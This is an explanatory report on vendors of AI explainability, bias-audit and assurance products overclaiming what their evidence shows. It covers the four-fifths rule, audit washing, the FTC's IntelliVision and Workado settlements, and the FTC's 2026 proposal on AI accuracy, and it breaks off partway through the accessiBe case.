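# Overclaiming by vendors of AI explainability and assurance products

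## What these products are and what their sellers promise

AI explainability and assurance products are software and services meant to show how an AI system reaches its results, how well it performs, or whether it treats people fairly. An employer that screens job applications with AI may want to know why the system ranked one applicant above another, whether it favours men, and whether using it could break the law. Few employers can work this out alone, so they turn to vendors. A vendor overclaims when it promises more than its evidence can support.

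Assurance is evidence, usually from someone other than the developer, that a system meets a stated requirement, though usage varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on a system's results, mostly after release, and "assurance" for a wider review that also covers how people designed and built the system. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls the practice of AI auditing "muddled and imprecise". A buyer who reads "audited" or "certified" on a website therefore learns little until the vendor says what was checked and which requirements it was checked against.

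### Explanation tools

Vendors sell explanation tools mostly to companies that build or run models, where the users are data scientists who debug the models and compliance staff who must account for the models' decisions. The usual method is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a model's output. Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30 percent, against 10 percent for some reference applicant. The tool divides the 20-point gap among the inputs, perhaps 12 points for missed payments, 5 for low income and 3 for a short time in the job. The buyer receives a chart of these numbers.

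At best, the chart shows which inputs the model relied on for that one prediction, and even this depends on the choice of reference applicant, or baseline. Against a baseline applicant with a 25 percent risk, only 5 points would remain to divide among the inputs, and their ranking could change. Google Cloud acknowledges this dependence in *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, its user documentation for one such tool, and warns that attributions alone "can't tell if your model is fair, unbiased, or of sound quality". The warning is correct, because a model can give no weight to an applicant's sex and still mark women down for gaps in employment. Google Cloud states its product's limits well, but in technical documentation, which engineers are more likely to read than the executives who sign the contract.

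### Bias audits and the four-fifths rule

A bias audit measures how a system's results differ between demographic groups. The buyers are usually vendors of hiring tools or employers that use them, and they often buy audits to meet legal requirements. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit for some hiring software.

Suppose an invented product, Tamarind, reads résumés and picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interview. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, so the rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For women it is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

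The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Tamarind passes, but one fewer woman would lower its ratio to 0.78. The rule is not the legal test of discrimination. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact and will generally not regard a higher one as such evidence. Smaller differences may also count if they are significant, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) contains the same wording on this point.

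The rule's official standing is now in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, had submitted a proposal to rescind the underlying guidelines for White House review. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action and January 2027 as the effective date, and added that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Vendors have built the 0.8 threshold into their products, where it will probably remain even if the guidelines are rescinded.

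BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024) shows what the buyer of an audit receives. BABL AI is an auditing firm, and its client Gem sells a product that uses a large language model to score résumés against a recruiter's criteria. The product ranks applicants but does not select them, so Gem computed a "scoring rate" for each group, the share of its members who scored above the median of all applicants. The impact ratio was 0.927 for women, 0.867 for Black applicants, and 0.834 for Black men when Gem split the groups by both sex and race. Every ratio in the report exceeds 0.8, and BABL AI's verdict was a pass.

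The same document is unusually open about its gaps. Of roughly 16,000 applicants, a quarter had no recorded gender and more than a quarter no recorded race. Black women made up less than 2 percent of the sample, so the document gives no impact ratio for them. Nobody tested for bias by age, disability, religion or six other characteristics. Gem used the default weights for its scoring criteria, although recruiters can change both. BABL AI wrote that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". The method has another limit. A recruiter who interviews the top twenty names on a ranked list is choosing from far above the median, where the gaps between groups may be larger or smaller than those Gem measured.

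At best, such an audit can show that one version of a tool, run on one dataset with particular settings, produced ratios of a certain size for the groups the audit covered.

### Assurance services

Other vendors sell repeated testing, monitoring or certification. Their customers are often AI vendors, who need something to show their own customers. The buyer gets a report or a public dashboard, and often a badge or a directory listing. Warden AI, which tests hiring software for bias, describes its service in *Warden AI*, an entry in a catalogue run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Warden says the service helps customers "win more deals, faster" and avoid bad publicity by ensuring that systems are "free from bias". Further down, it concedes that the available data are sometimes insufficient for certain groups or kinds of bias. The OECD adds that it neither vets nor endorses the tools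 in the catalogue, but a buyer who sees only the OECD's name could easily miss this disclaimer.

Unlike a single audit, good monitoring can catch a fault that an update introduces. It can also show that a system kept meeting a stated requirement in the tests the monitor ran. A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a published standard. It is only as informative as that standard, which may cover a company's procedures rather than how its product behaves.

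### Four strengths of claim

Tamarind's vendor could advertise its results in at least four ways:

1. We measured Tamarind's selection rates for men and women.
2. Tamarind met the 0.8 threshold.
3. Tamarind complies with New York City's bias-audit law.
4. Tamarind is free of bias.

To support the claim of measurement, the vendor needs the counts, the date, the version of the product and an account of where the data came from. The account matters because it can reveal limitations in the data. BABL AI, the auditor, cautioned in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) that sex and race had to be inferred because no self-declared labels were available, and that the test data were limited in amount and quality.

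The threshold claim needs a reason for choosing that threshold and an estimate of chance error. With 100 men and 100 women, an observed ratio of 0.8 is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true ratio from about 0.59 to 1.09. With 10,000 of each, the range narrows to about 0.78 to 0.83, but Tamarind's vendor would print the same "0.8" in both cases.

Claims of compliance are different because compliance depends on things the vendor does not control. The employer has to publish results and notify applicants, and the software cannot do this for them. BABL AI was careful about this too, leaving notification out of its audit of Gem and declining to say whether the law covers Gem's product.

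A vendor cannot show that a product is "free of bias" by running more tests that find none. That claim covers every group, setting and future use, under every reasonable definition of fairness, and some of these definitions conflict with one another. A test that finds no bias is useful, but it shows only that the vendor looked for bias and did not find it.

In April 2026 Whippy (2026), which sells an AI recruiter, announced that its product had been "independently audited and certified for unbiased hiring". The evidence was a test by Warden AI, which used 7,760 candidate profiles to check for bias by sex, race and combinations of the two. The product's fairness score was 0.98, and the pass mark was 0.80. Whippy says Warden writes synthetic profiles that are identical except for one demographic signal, then compares their scores. This is a sensible way to test whether a tool treats otherwise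 identical candidates differently, and 0.98 is a good result. But the test cannot detect whether a tool rejects more women because it penalises career gaps, since the matched profiles all have the same career.

The pass mark is stranger, because the four-fifths rule concerns real applicant pools, whose members differ in many ways, and it allows for those differences. Matched profiles differ only in sex or race, yet a tool that gave women 81 percent of the score it gave men with the same résumé would pass. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, compared the rule's use in measuring AI systems to the off-label use of drugs, since regulators wrote it for US employment decisions. Kaye's group reviewed 18 AI governance tools and found that 38 percent either suggested automated versions of the rule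 or at least mentioned explanation methods that researchers dispute.

Whippy corrects its own announcement on an undated page that appears to be later. There it tells buyers to be wary of any vendor that claims to be "fully compliant" or "certified bias-free", and explains that an audit report is not by itself a legal certification. It also describes wider tests, which cover age, disability and religion.

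inploi's *Fair, transparent and audited* (2025) falls somewhere in between. The company, which sells software that scores job applications, reported "no measurable bias across gender, race, or intersectional groups" and conceded that no AI application is flawless. "No measurable bias" is close to a claim of measurement, provided the reader notices the word "measurable" and asks what Warden AI, again the auditor, was able to measure.

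### Who tests and who pays

A developer that tests its own system pays for the work, has full access to the code and data, and wants the system to pass. A customer that tests a tool on its own applicants also pays, and it sees how the tool performs under the conditions that matter to it, but it can rarely look inside the model and may already have signed the contract. A third-party audit is done by a body that neither built nor uses the system. This only partly solves the problem of self-interest, because in commercial practice the audited company usually pays for the audit.

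The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* classes an auditor under contract to the company as a second party and reserves "third party" for auditors who come entirely from outside. These labels can also obscure who ran the tests. Gem ran its own bias tests, and BABL AI checked Gem's methods, documents and samples of its data. BABL AI states that its fee does not depend on its verdict, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again the next year. Whippy advises buyers to look for an auditor "with no stake in the outcome", a standard that an auditor who depends on vendors' fees will struggle to meet.

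The Netherlands Court of Audit is publicly funded, so its incentives differ from those of an auditor that a vendor pays for certification. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms used by the government, and six failed. It had deliberately looked for high-risk systems, so the failure rate is weak evidence about algorithms in general.

Buyers cannot tell how rigorous an audit was. Suppose a rigorous audit of Tamarind costs $80,000 and takes four months, while a light one costs $5,000 and takes a week, and both earn the same green tick. Customers will pay no more for Tamarind with the rigorous audit than with the light one, so a vendor that chooses the rigorous audit spends an extra $75,000 and risks a bad result for no return. Even if nobody lies, careful auditors lose business to quick ones over time.

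It is hard to say how far this describes the market, but there are signs of it. inploi lists "faster procurement" first among the benefits of its audit, and quotes a customer who used the audit in place of scrutiny, calling it "a shortcut through what would've been six months of risk assessment". Buyers also can't easily find out which methods work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found that only 36.3 percent came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective.

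Reputation is probably a weaker check on AI auditors than on accountants, who work to common standards and can face lawsuits from third parties who relied on them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which borrows its methods from financial auditing, concedes that in AI the guardrails on audit quality "are only starting to emerge". Reputation also works only when failures are visible, and an applicant rejected by a biased screening tool seldom learns why.

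### False, unsupported and misleading claims

If Tamarind's vendor advertises an impact ratio of 0.9, the claim is false. If it calls Tamarind fair without having tested it, the claim is unsupported, though it may be true. US advertising law still requires the vendor to have evidence for a factual claim, called substantiation, when it makes the claim. If the vendor writes "independently audited for bias" after an audit that covered only sex, the statement is true but misleading, because a reader will assume the audit also covered race, age and disability. A fact-checker will catch the false impact ratio, but someone has to read the audit to discover its narrow scope.

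The term "safety-washing" covers all of these. It means presenting a product as safe, fair or checked when the evidence does not support the claim. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. People in AI ethics seem to have used it by 2018, and it caught on among AI-safety researchers in 2022. Its meaning has since broadened. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* applies it to safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track a model's general capability. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing".

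Audit washing means using a narrow or weak audit to suggest that a system is free of problems the audit did not examine. Goodman and Trehu examined the practice in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022). Their version for the German Marshall Fund describes it as related to greenwashing and ethics washing, and cites a 2021 article by Mona Sloane on the risk. One of their examples predates AI auditing. When the Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment, and the assessor checks the company against the company's own goals. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period it covered, including in cases that suggested Google had broken federal wiretapping law.

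## The FTC and claims of unbiased AI

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal agency that acts against misleading claims of this kind. Its authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress wrote those words decades before anyone sold AI, and they set no standard of fairness for software. The ban on deception does not stop a company from selling a face scanner that works badly for women, as long as the company does not mislead buyers about that. Other laws determine whether buyers may use the scanner.

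### The test for deception

The FTC's test for deception comes from a policy statement published in 1984. A company deceives if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Implied claims count as well as express ones. The FTC does not have to find a particular consumer who was fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, points out that the FTC has consistently counted businesses and workers as consumers, which matters because most buyers of AI assurance are companies.

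The seller must also have its evidence when it makes the claim. If the vendor of Tamarind, the invented résumé screener, advertises nearly equal selection rates in January but first measures them in June, the January advertisement breaks the rule, even if the June test finds an impact ratio of 0.97.

This requirement means the FTC can challenge a claim without proving that the product is biased, which would be difficult because its lawyers would need the software, suitable data and a definition of bias. They can instead ask the company for its tests and check whether those support the claim.

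### IntelliVision and "zero gender or racial bias"

The FTC used both routes against IntelliVision Technologies, a facial recognition software company in San Jose, California. Many of its customers were equipment manufacturers. Its parent company sold a home security system and a smart-home touch panel that used the software to recognise residents' faces.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, covers advertising that began in late 2018, some of which ran until early 2024. IntelliVision promised on its website "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". In presentations to trade customers, it claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It also advertised that no photo or video could fool its anti-spoofing check, which is supposed to tell a live face from a picture of one.

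According to the FTC, IntelliVision had actually trained the software on images of about 100,000 different people, and had then generated variants of those images. This is a sensible technique, since tilted or darkened copies of a photograph can teach a model to cope with odd angles and poor light. But it also inflates the image count, because twenty pictures each of 100,000 people make two million pictures, and extra pictures of the same person teach the model very little about faces from other populations. IntelliVision had credited its supposed lack of bias to the size and variety of its training data, so the smaller number of people undercut that claim too.

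The evidence on accuracy came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests facial recognition algorithms and publishes the results. An algorithm can mistake two different people for the same person, which is called a false match or false positive, or fail to recognise a registered user, which is called a false non-match or false negative. At a front door, a false match lets a stranger in and a false non-match locks the owner out. NIST has found that many algorithms produce significantly more false matches for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men.

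IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. None ranked among the 100 best algorithms NIST had tested as of 19 December 2023, measured by false non-match rate. The FTC cited this ranking as one example of results that placed IntelliVision outside the top tier. The complaint gives no figures for the demographic differences. Still, the company had advertised zero bias for years, and for part of that time a public government website showed unequal error rates for its algorithms.

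The FTC worded its charges according to what it could prove. It called the claims about top accuracy and millions of faces false or misleading. It called the claims about bias and spoofing false or misleading, or unsubstantiated when IntelliVision made them. The FTC could therefore have won on bias without proving that the software was biased. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge tested them.

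### What the settlement required

The FTC finalized the settlement in January 2025 by a vote of 5 to 0, after receiving no public comments. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, IntelliVision may not misrepresent how accurate its facial recognition is, how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or how well it detects spoofing. It also may not claim accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" that supports the claim. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that experts in the field generally accept.

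IntelliVision must document the dates, methods and results of those tests, the number of images used, and the number of different people in them. It must also list any techniques that altered the images, presumably because of the 100,000 faces, and keep any information that calls the results into question. A careful buyer could ask any vendor for the same records.

The order runs for at least 20 years, and the FTC said each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744. IntelliVision paid nothing for the original advertising, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The settlement also did not require IntelliVision to delete its models, notify its customers or hire the kind of outside auditor that the FTC often demands in privacy cases. The company could comply without making the software less biased, by removing the word "bias" from its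 website and selling the same product.

A year earlier, the FTC had been much harsher with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, banning it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to prevent harm to its customers when it used the technology. The allegations against IntelliVision were about its advertising, and the remedy was limited to advertising as well.

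### Ferguson on the meaning of "bias"

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners and now its chairman, supported the case but wrote separately about the word "bias". In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) worried that people would take the FTC to mean that software is unbiased only if it makes both kinds of error at equal rates across race and sex. He declined to adopt that definition or any other, and wrote that the question is "open to philosophical and political dispute". Bias might instead refer to what the developers intended, or to how diligently they avoided creating artificial disparities. It might also depend on whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world, or a limitation that would be impossible or uneconomical to overcome.

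IntelliVision could not benefit from that dispute, because it had not defined "bias". Ferguson reasoned that a seller who makes an ambiguous claim must substantiate every reasonable interpretation of it. He drew this principle from the 1984 policy statement on deception, under which a seller is liable if reasonable consumers take several meanings from a claim and one of them is false. A reasonable buyer could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean equal error rates, and IntelliVision's error rates were not equal.

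Suppose a vendor tests a face-scanning lock on two groups of people, and every stranger who tries to unlock it is from the same group as its owner.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed matches (the lock rejects its owner) | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| False matches (the lock admits a stranger) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A vendor that takes bias to mean a difference in missed matches can sincerely call this lock unbiased, even though strangers get past it ten times as often in Group B as in Group A. At a front door, the difference is nine extra intrusions per 100,000 attempts, which may seem tolerable. But a shop might use the same software to compare each customer with a list of 10,000 suspected thieves, all from the customer's own group. If the errors are independent, an innocent customer's chance of matching someone on the list is about 10 percent in Group A and about 63 percent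 in Group B.

The vendor could require a closer match before the software accepts a face from Group B. This might bring false matches down to 1 in 100,000, as in Group A, but a stricter cutoff also rejects more genuine owners, so missed matches in Group B might rise to 5 in 100. The lock would then satisfy a buyer who cares about false matches but not one who cares about missed matches. Unless the vendor builds a better model, it can't support both readings of "zero bias". The vendor can easily support a claim such as "missed matches were 2 percent in both groups in our March test".

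Ferguson's principle lets the FTC act on a claim of unbiased AI without first settling what bias is, and it gives vendors a reason to say which measure they used. But somebody must decide which interpretations are reasonable, and the 1984 policy on substantiation offers little guidance beyond an assurance that the FTC will challenge only reasonable ones. A vendor can also define bias by whichever measure makes its product look best, and a buyer who has never heard of false matches will not notice. The principle also comes from a concurrence, which explains one commissioner's vote and does not bind the FTC.

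Ferguson's own description of the evidence was a little imprecise. He wrote that error rates differed substantially across "sex and racial lines", but the paragraph of the complaint he cited doesn't give the size of the differences, and it covers sex and region of birth, which is only a rough proxy for race.

### The 2026 proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

Under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC has proposed applying deception law to how companies adjust their systems' outputs, including adjustments meant to prevent discrimination. The proposal stems from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025. It directed the agency to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Its wording implied that the Act overrides some of those laws. The FTC (2026) published its proposed policy statement on July 1, after a 2–0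 vote, and took comments until the end of the month.

The FTC argues that when AI companies sell their systems as tools for solving problems, they represent, expressly or by implication, that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It says consumers rely on this. According to *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the FTC's main evidence is one AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time. The FTC concludes that a company misleads consumers if it secretly steers its system towards some other goal, whether it is pursuing its own politics, giving in to public pressure or trying to obey a state law.

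The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Hallucinations, the false statements that models make by mistake, do not by themselves count as deception on this theory, because no one designed them to serve a hidden goal. A company can also escape liability through disclosure, but a notice "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) adds that the more a notice contradicts what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent it must be.

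Part of this is ordinary consumer law. If a company advertises a neutral chatbot but secretly instructs it to favour one party, it has misdescribed its product, much as IntelliVision allegedly did. Moriarty (2026), a privacy lawyer who advised Ferguson's predecessor Lina Khan, reads the proposal this way in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, arguing that its legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models but not the models' output. On this reading, a company may build a chatbot with a political slant as long as it does not represent the chatbot as neutral.

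The FTC's proposal finds a representation too easily. IntelliVision had put "zero gender or racial bias" on its website, but the proposal attributes an implied promise to the whole industry. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that under the FTC's 1984 statement the agency must find a representation and may not assume one. If an implied meaning is not evident from the words, the agency needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand them that way.

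The 90 percent figure is poor evidence of this. People leave answers unchecked because the question is trivial or checking is slow. For example, someone who accepts a chatbot's soup recipe probably has no view of the developer's objectives. The nonprofit Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites surveys finding widespread distrust of AI. It adds that the FTC named no documented case in which a company deceived a user by trying to comply with civil-rights protections or a state AI law.

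Moriarty finds another obstacle in an older FTC case. International Harvester sold tractors from which hot fuel could erupt, and FTC staff argued that offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to treat that kind of silence as deception, because doing so would expand the concept "virtually without limits". The FTC can reply that AI companies have not been silent, since they advertise their systems as "helpful" and "useful and reliable". That distinction is fair but limited, because a person can believe that an assistant is helpful and also expect it to obey the law.

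The ACLU makes this last point and supports it with a British survey in which 91 percent of adults said that AI should treat people fairly. But the survey measured what people in Britain want, which is only indirect evidence of what American buyers expect from a product. Neither side has produced a study in which people see an advertisement for an AI product and say what they think it promises.

### Colorado's revised AI Act

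Colorado provides the FTC's main example of a state law that could push companies into deception. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024, with duties to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original was due to begin. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new regime as lighter.

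The new act applies from January 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. This includes software that produces scores or rankings to assist a human decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Tamarind would probably be covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that developers and users have documentation and transparency duties. A rejected applicant can ask for meaningful human review and have wrong personal data corrected on request. The state attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, according to a summary on LegiList, a legislation-tracking site.

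The revised act consists largely of disclosure duties, but the FTC objects to it because, as Arnold & Porter explain, the agency believes it could make an AI company liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. A vendor worried about liability might then alter its outputs without telling anyone. The act does put some pressure on vendors. Holland & Knight (2026) highlight a provision that voids any contract clause requiring one party to cover another's liability for that other party's own discriminatory acts. But *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Mondaq, 2026) points out that a vendor's liability depends on the intended use of its product, which limits the pressure.

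Moriarty adds that the revised act uses existing federal and state civil-rights laws as its standard. If so, the FTC's objection applies far beyond Colorado, because a vendor in any state might adjust its outputs to comply with those laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warns that companies could come to see compliance with long-standing bans on disparate impact as a legal risk.

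Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, so it must show a conflict. One kind of conflict arises when nobody can obey both laws. That is hard to show here, because the FTC accepts that companies can avoid deception through adequate disclosure, and Steptoe identifies disclosure as a way to comply with both the FTC Act and Colorado's law. The other kind arises when a state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. Moriarty recalls that Ferguson called this theory "an incoherent doctrine" while serving as Virginia's solicitor general.

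Arnold & Porter make the best version of the obstruction argument. They suggest the FTC could say that Colorado's law pushes developers into changes they would find difficult to disclose fully. This is possible, but it is a prediction about how vendors will behave under a law that has not yet taken effect. It is also hard to reconcile with the law's requirement that developers disclose more.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with counterparts from 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argues that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. The states seem to be right about this. Steptoe also notes that the FTC's statement would not itself preempt any state law, though a company could cite it in court.

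Critics also object on First Amendment grounds. TechFreedom (2026) complains that the FTC never explains how its power over misleading advertising could extend to developers' choices about what their models output. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems, but urges the agency to use Section 5 with restraint. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. The First Amendment argument matters less for screening software than for chatbots. The ACLU distinguishes a model's speech from its use in decisions about jobs or housing, and regards discrimination in those decisions as conduct that governments may regulate.

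The proposal does not appear to be final. News coverage from September to early December 2026 seems to contain no report of its adoption or of a lawsuit against it. A suit over a draft would probably fail, since courts generally review only final agency decisions. Even after adoption, courts might not decide the preemption question until a dispute arises over a particular state law. Separately, when Polis signed Colorado's act, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the act's start.

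### What this could mean for sellers of bias mitigation

Bias mitigation means changing a system's data, design or cutoffs to reduce differences between groups. Suppose Tamarind marks applicants down for career gaps, and its vendor removes that input. The impact ratio for women rises from 0.72 to 0.86. If career gaps did not help predict job performance, Tamarind's predictions become no worse and may improve. If they helped slightly, the share of correct predictions might fall from 71 to 70 percent. The FTC's theory is convincing mainly in the second case, and only if the vendor advertises the most accurate predictions available without disclosing the change.

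How often bias mitigation reduces accuracy is an empirical question, but both sides mostly treat it as settled. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other states write that none of the adjustments companies make to comply with anti-discrimination law reduces "accuracy". They give good examples of bias that was itself an error, including a genetics tool that was less accurate for non-white patients because its training data came from a racially homogeneous group. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, which had nothing to do with their qualifications. Correcting faults like these should improve a product, but the examples don't show that every correction will.

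The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* overstates the FTC's position when it accuses the agency of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. The proposal is narrower and concerns undisclosed steering. However, the FTC warns of lost accuracy without having measured any.

"Accuracy" is about as ambiguous as "bias". When the lock's vendor demanded a closer match for Group B, false matches fell and missed matches rose. Whether the lock became more accurate depends on how often strangers try the door and how much each kind of error matters to the owner. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that the FTC has not clearly defined the term. Ferguson's concurrence suggests that a vendor advertising "accurate" software without saying more should have to support every reasonable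 meaning of the word, including equal accuracy for men and women. Correcting a gap between the two would then bring the product closer to its advertising.

A company that sells mitigation openly faces little risk from its direct customers, because an employer that buys a tool advertised as reducing group differences has little basis for complaining when it does. The position is less clear for the people the tool assesses. Arnold & Porter reads the proposal as suggesting that disclosures may have to change the expectations of other people the company uses the system on, such as its employees. The firm also doubts that a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

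Developers that build bias mitigation into a general product without mentioning it face more risk, and some may stop doing it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gives the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similarly situated Black ones. It argues that, under the FTC's theory, a company that tried to fix this could be accused of deception. A court would probably reject that accusation, since the system was making different predictions about people who were alike in the relevant respects. But a cautious legal department might advise against the fix well before a court could rule on it.

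A vendor that wants to satisfy both the IntelliVision order's standard and the proposal would be safest publishing what it changed and how the results changed. Tamarind's vendor could say that it stopped considering career gaps, that the impact ratio for women rose from 0.72 to 0.86, and that correct predictions fell from 71 to 70 percent in a test on 5,000 past applicants.

The proposal's critics do not object to the FTC's older approach to such claims. The ACLU welcomed enforcement against companies that misrepresent how well their AI products perform, and noted that it had asked the FTC to investigate how the consulting firm Aon marketed hiring tests.

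## Accuracy and compliance claims by Workado, accessiBe and Pieces

An accuracy figure such as 98 percent describes how a product did on one set of cases, and a vendor can quote it to customers whose cases are quite different. Such a claim is therefore not necessarily easier to check than a claim of zero bias, even though it contains a number. The FTC settled with Workado and accessiBe under the substantiation rule it had used against IntelliVision. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies under the state's consumer law.

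### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text. A user pasted in a passage, and the detector coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how "robotic" it looked. From September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised that the detector could tell human text from text written by ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard with 98.3 percent accuracy. It also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

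According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis, and had not trained the detector itself. Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* describes how they trained their academic detectors on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by researchers and half by ChatGPT. The students put the word "academic" in the name of the model that Workado later used, and it was 98.2 percent accurate on other abstracts of the same kind.

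A detector like this learns whatever separates the human-written examples from the AI-written ones in its training data, which may not distinguish AI writing in general. If all the examples are abstracts, the useful clues might include how ChatGPT phrases a finding or how rarely it reports an exact figure. A blog post about kitchen tiles has no findings, so those clues disappear. ChatGPT's habits in marketing copy may be absent from the training examples, and Claude and Bard may have different habits.

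The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and posted the results online, where Workado could have read them. The last row of this table is calculated from the published figures, assuming that each test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts and that both figures for non-academic text came from the same test.

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
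| AI texts correctly flagged | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human texts correctly cleared | about 97% | about 96% |

If those assumptions hold, the detector lost accuracy only because it missed AI texts, and it still rarely flagged human writing as AI-generated.

The FTC muddled this point and misstated the detector's accuracy when it announced the case. The agency gave 53 percent as the detector's accuracy on general text, and a senior official called the product "no better than a coin toss". Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) repeated the figure. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of all human-written texts as AI-generated, whereas this detector seems to have flagged about one in 25.

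The complaint limits the coin-toss comparison to users who wanted to know whether their own AI-written copy would be caught. Workado marketed to these users, and even advertised a version that would make AI text undetectable. For them, 53.2 percent is the right figure, and they could learn very little from a green result.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued the final order in August 2025. The order requires no payment, but it bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also email its subscribers an FTC-written notice that it has stopped making the 98 percent claim. The most useful term requires Workado to keep documents explaining why its test data suit the uses it expects, an issue it apparently never considered with the abstracts.

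Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the order to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims already dealt with the problem. That approach is reasonable for a company whose own source had published the unflattering results, but it would work less well where the only tests are the vendor's.

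### accessiBe and automatic compliance

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. They require, for example, that visitors can reach every control with a keyboard, and that images have a text description (alt text) that screen-reading software can read aloud to blind visitors.

accessiBe sells accessWidget, a plug-in that modifies a website as it loads. The company advertised that one line of code would make any website compliant within 48 hours, at $490 a year for a small site. An interface for adjusting fonts and colours would meet 30 percent of the requirements at once. AI would then handle the other 70 percent, and rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant.

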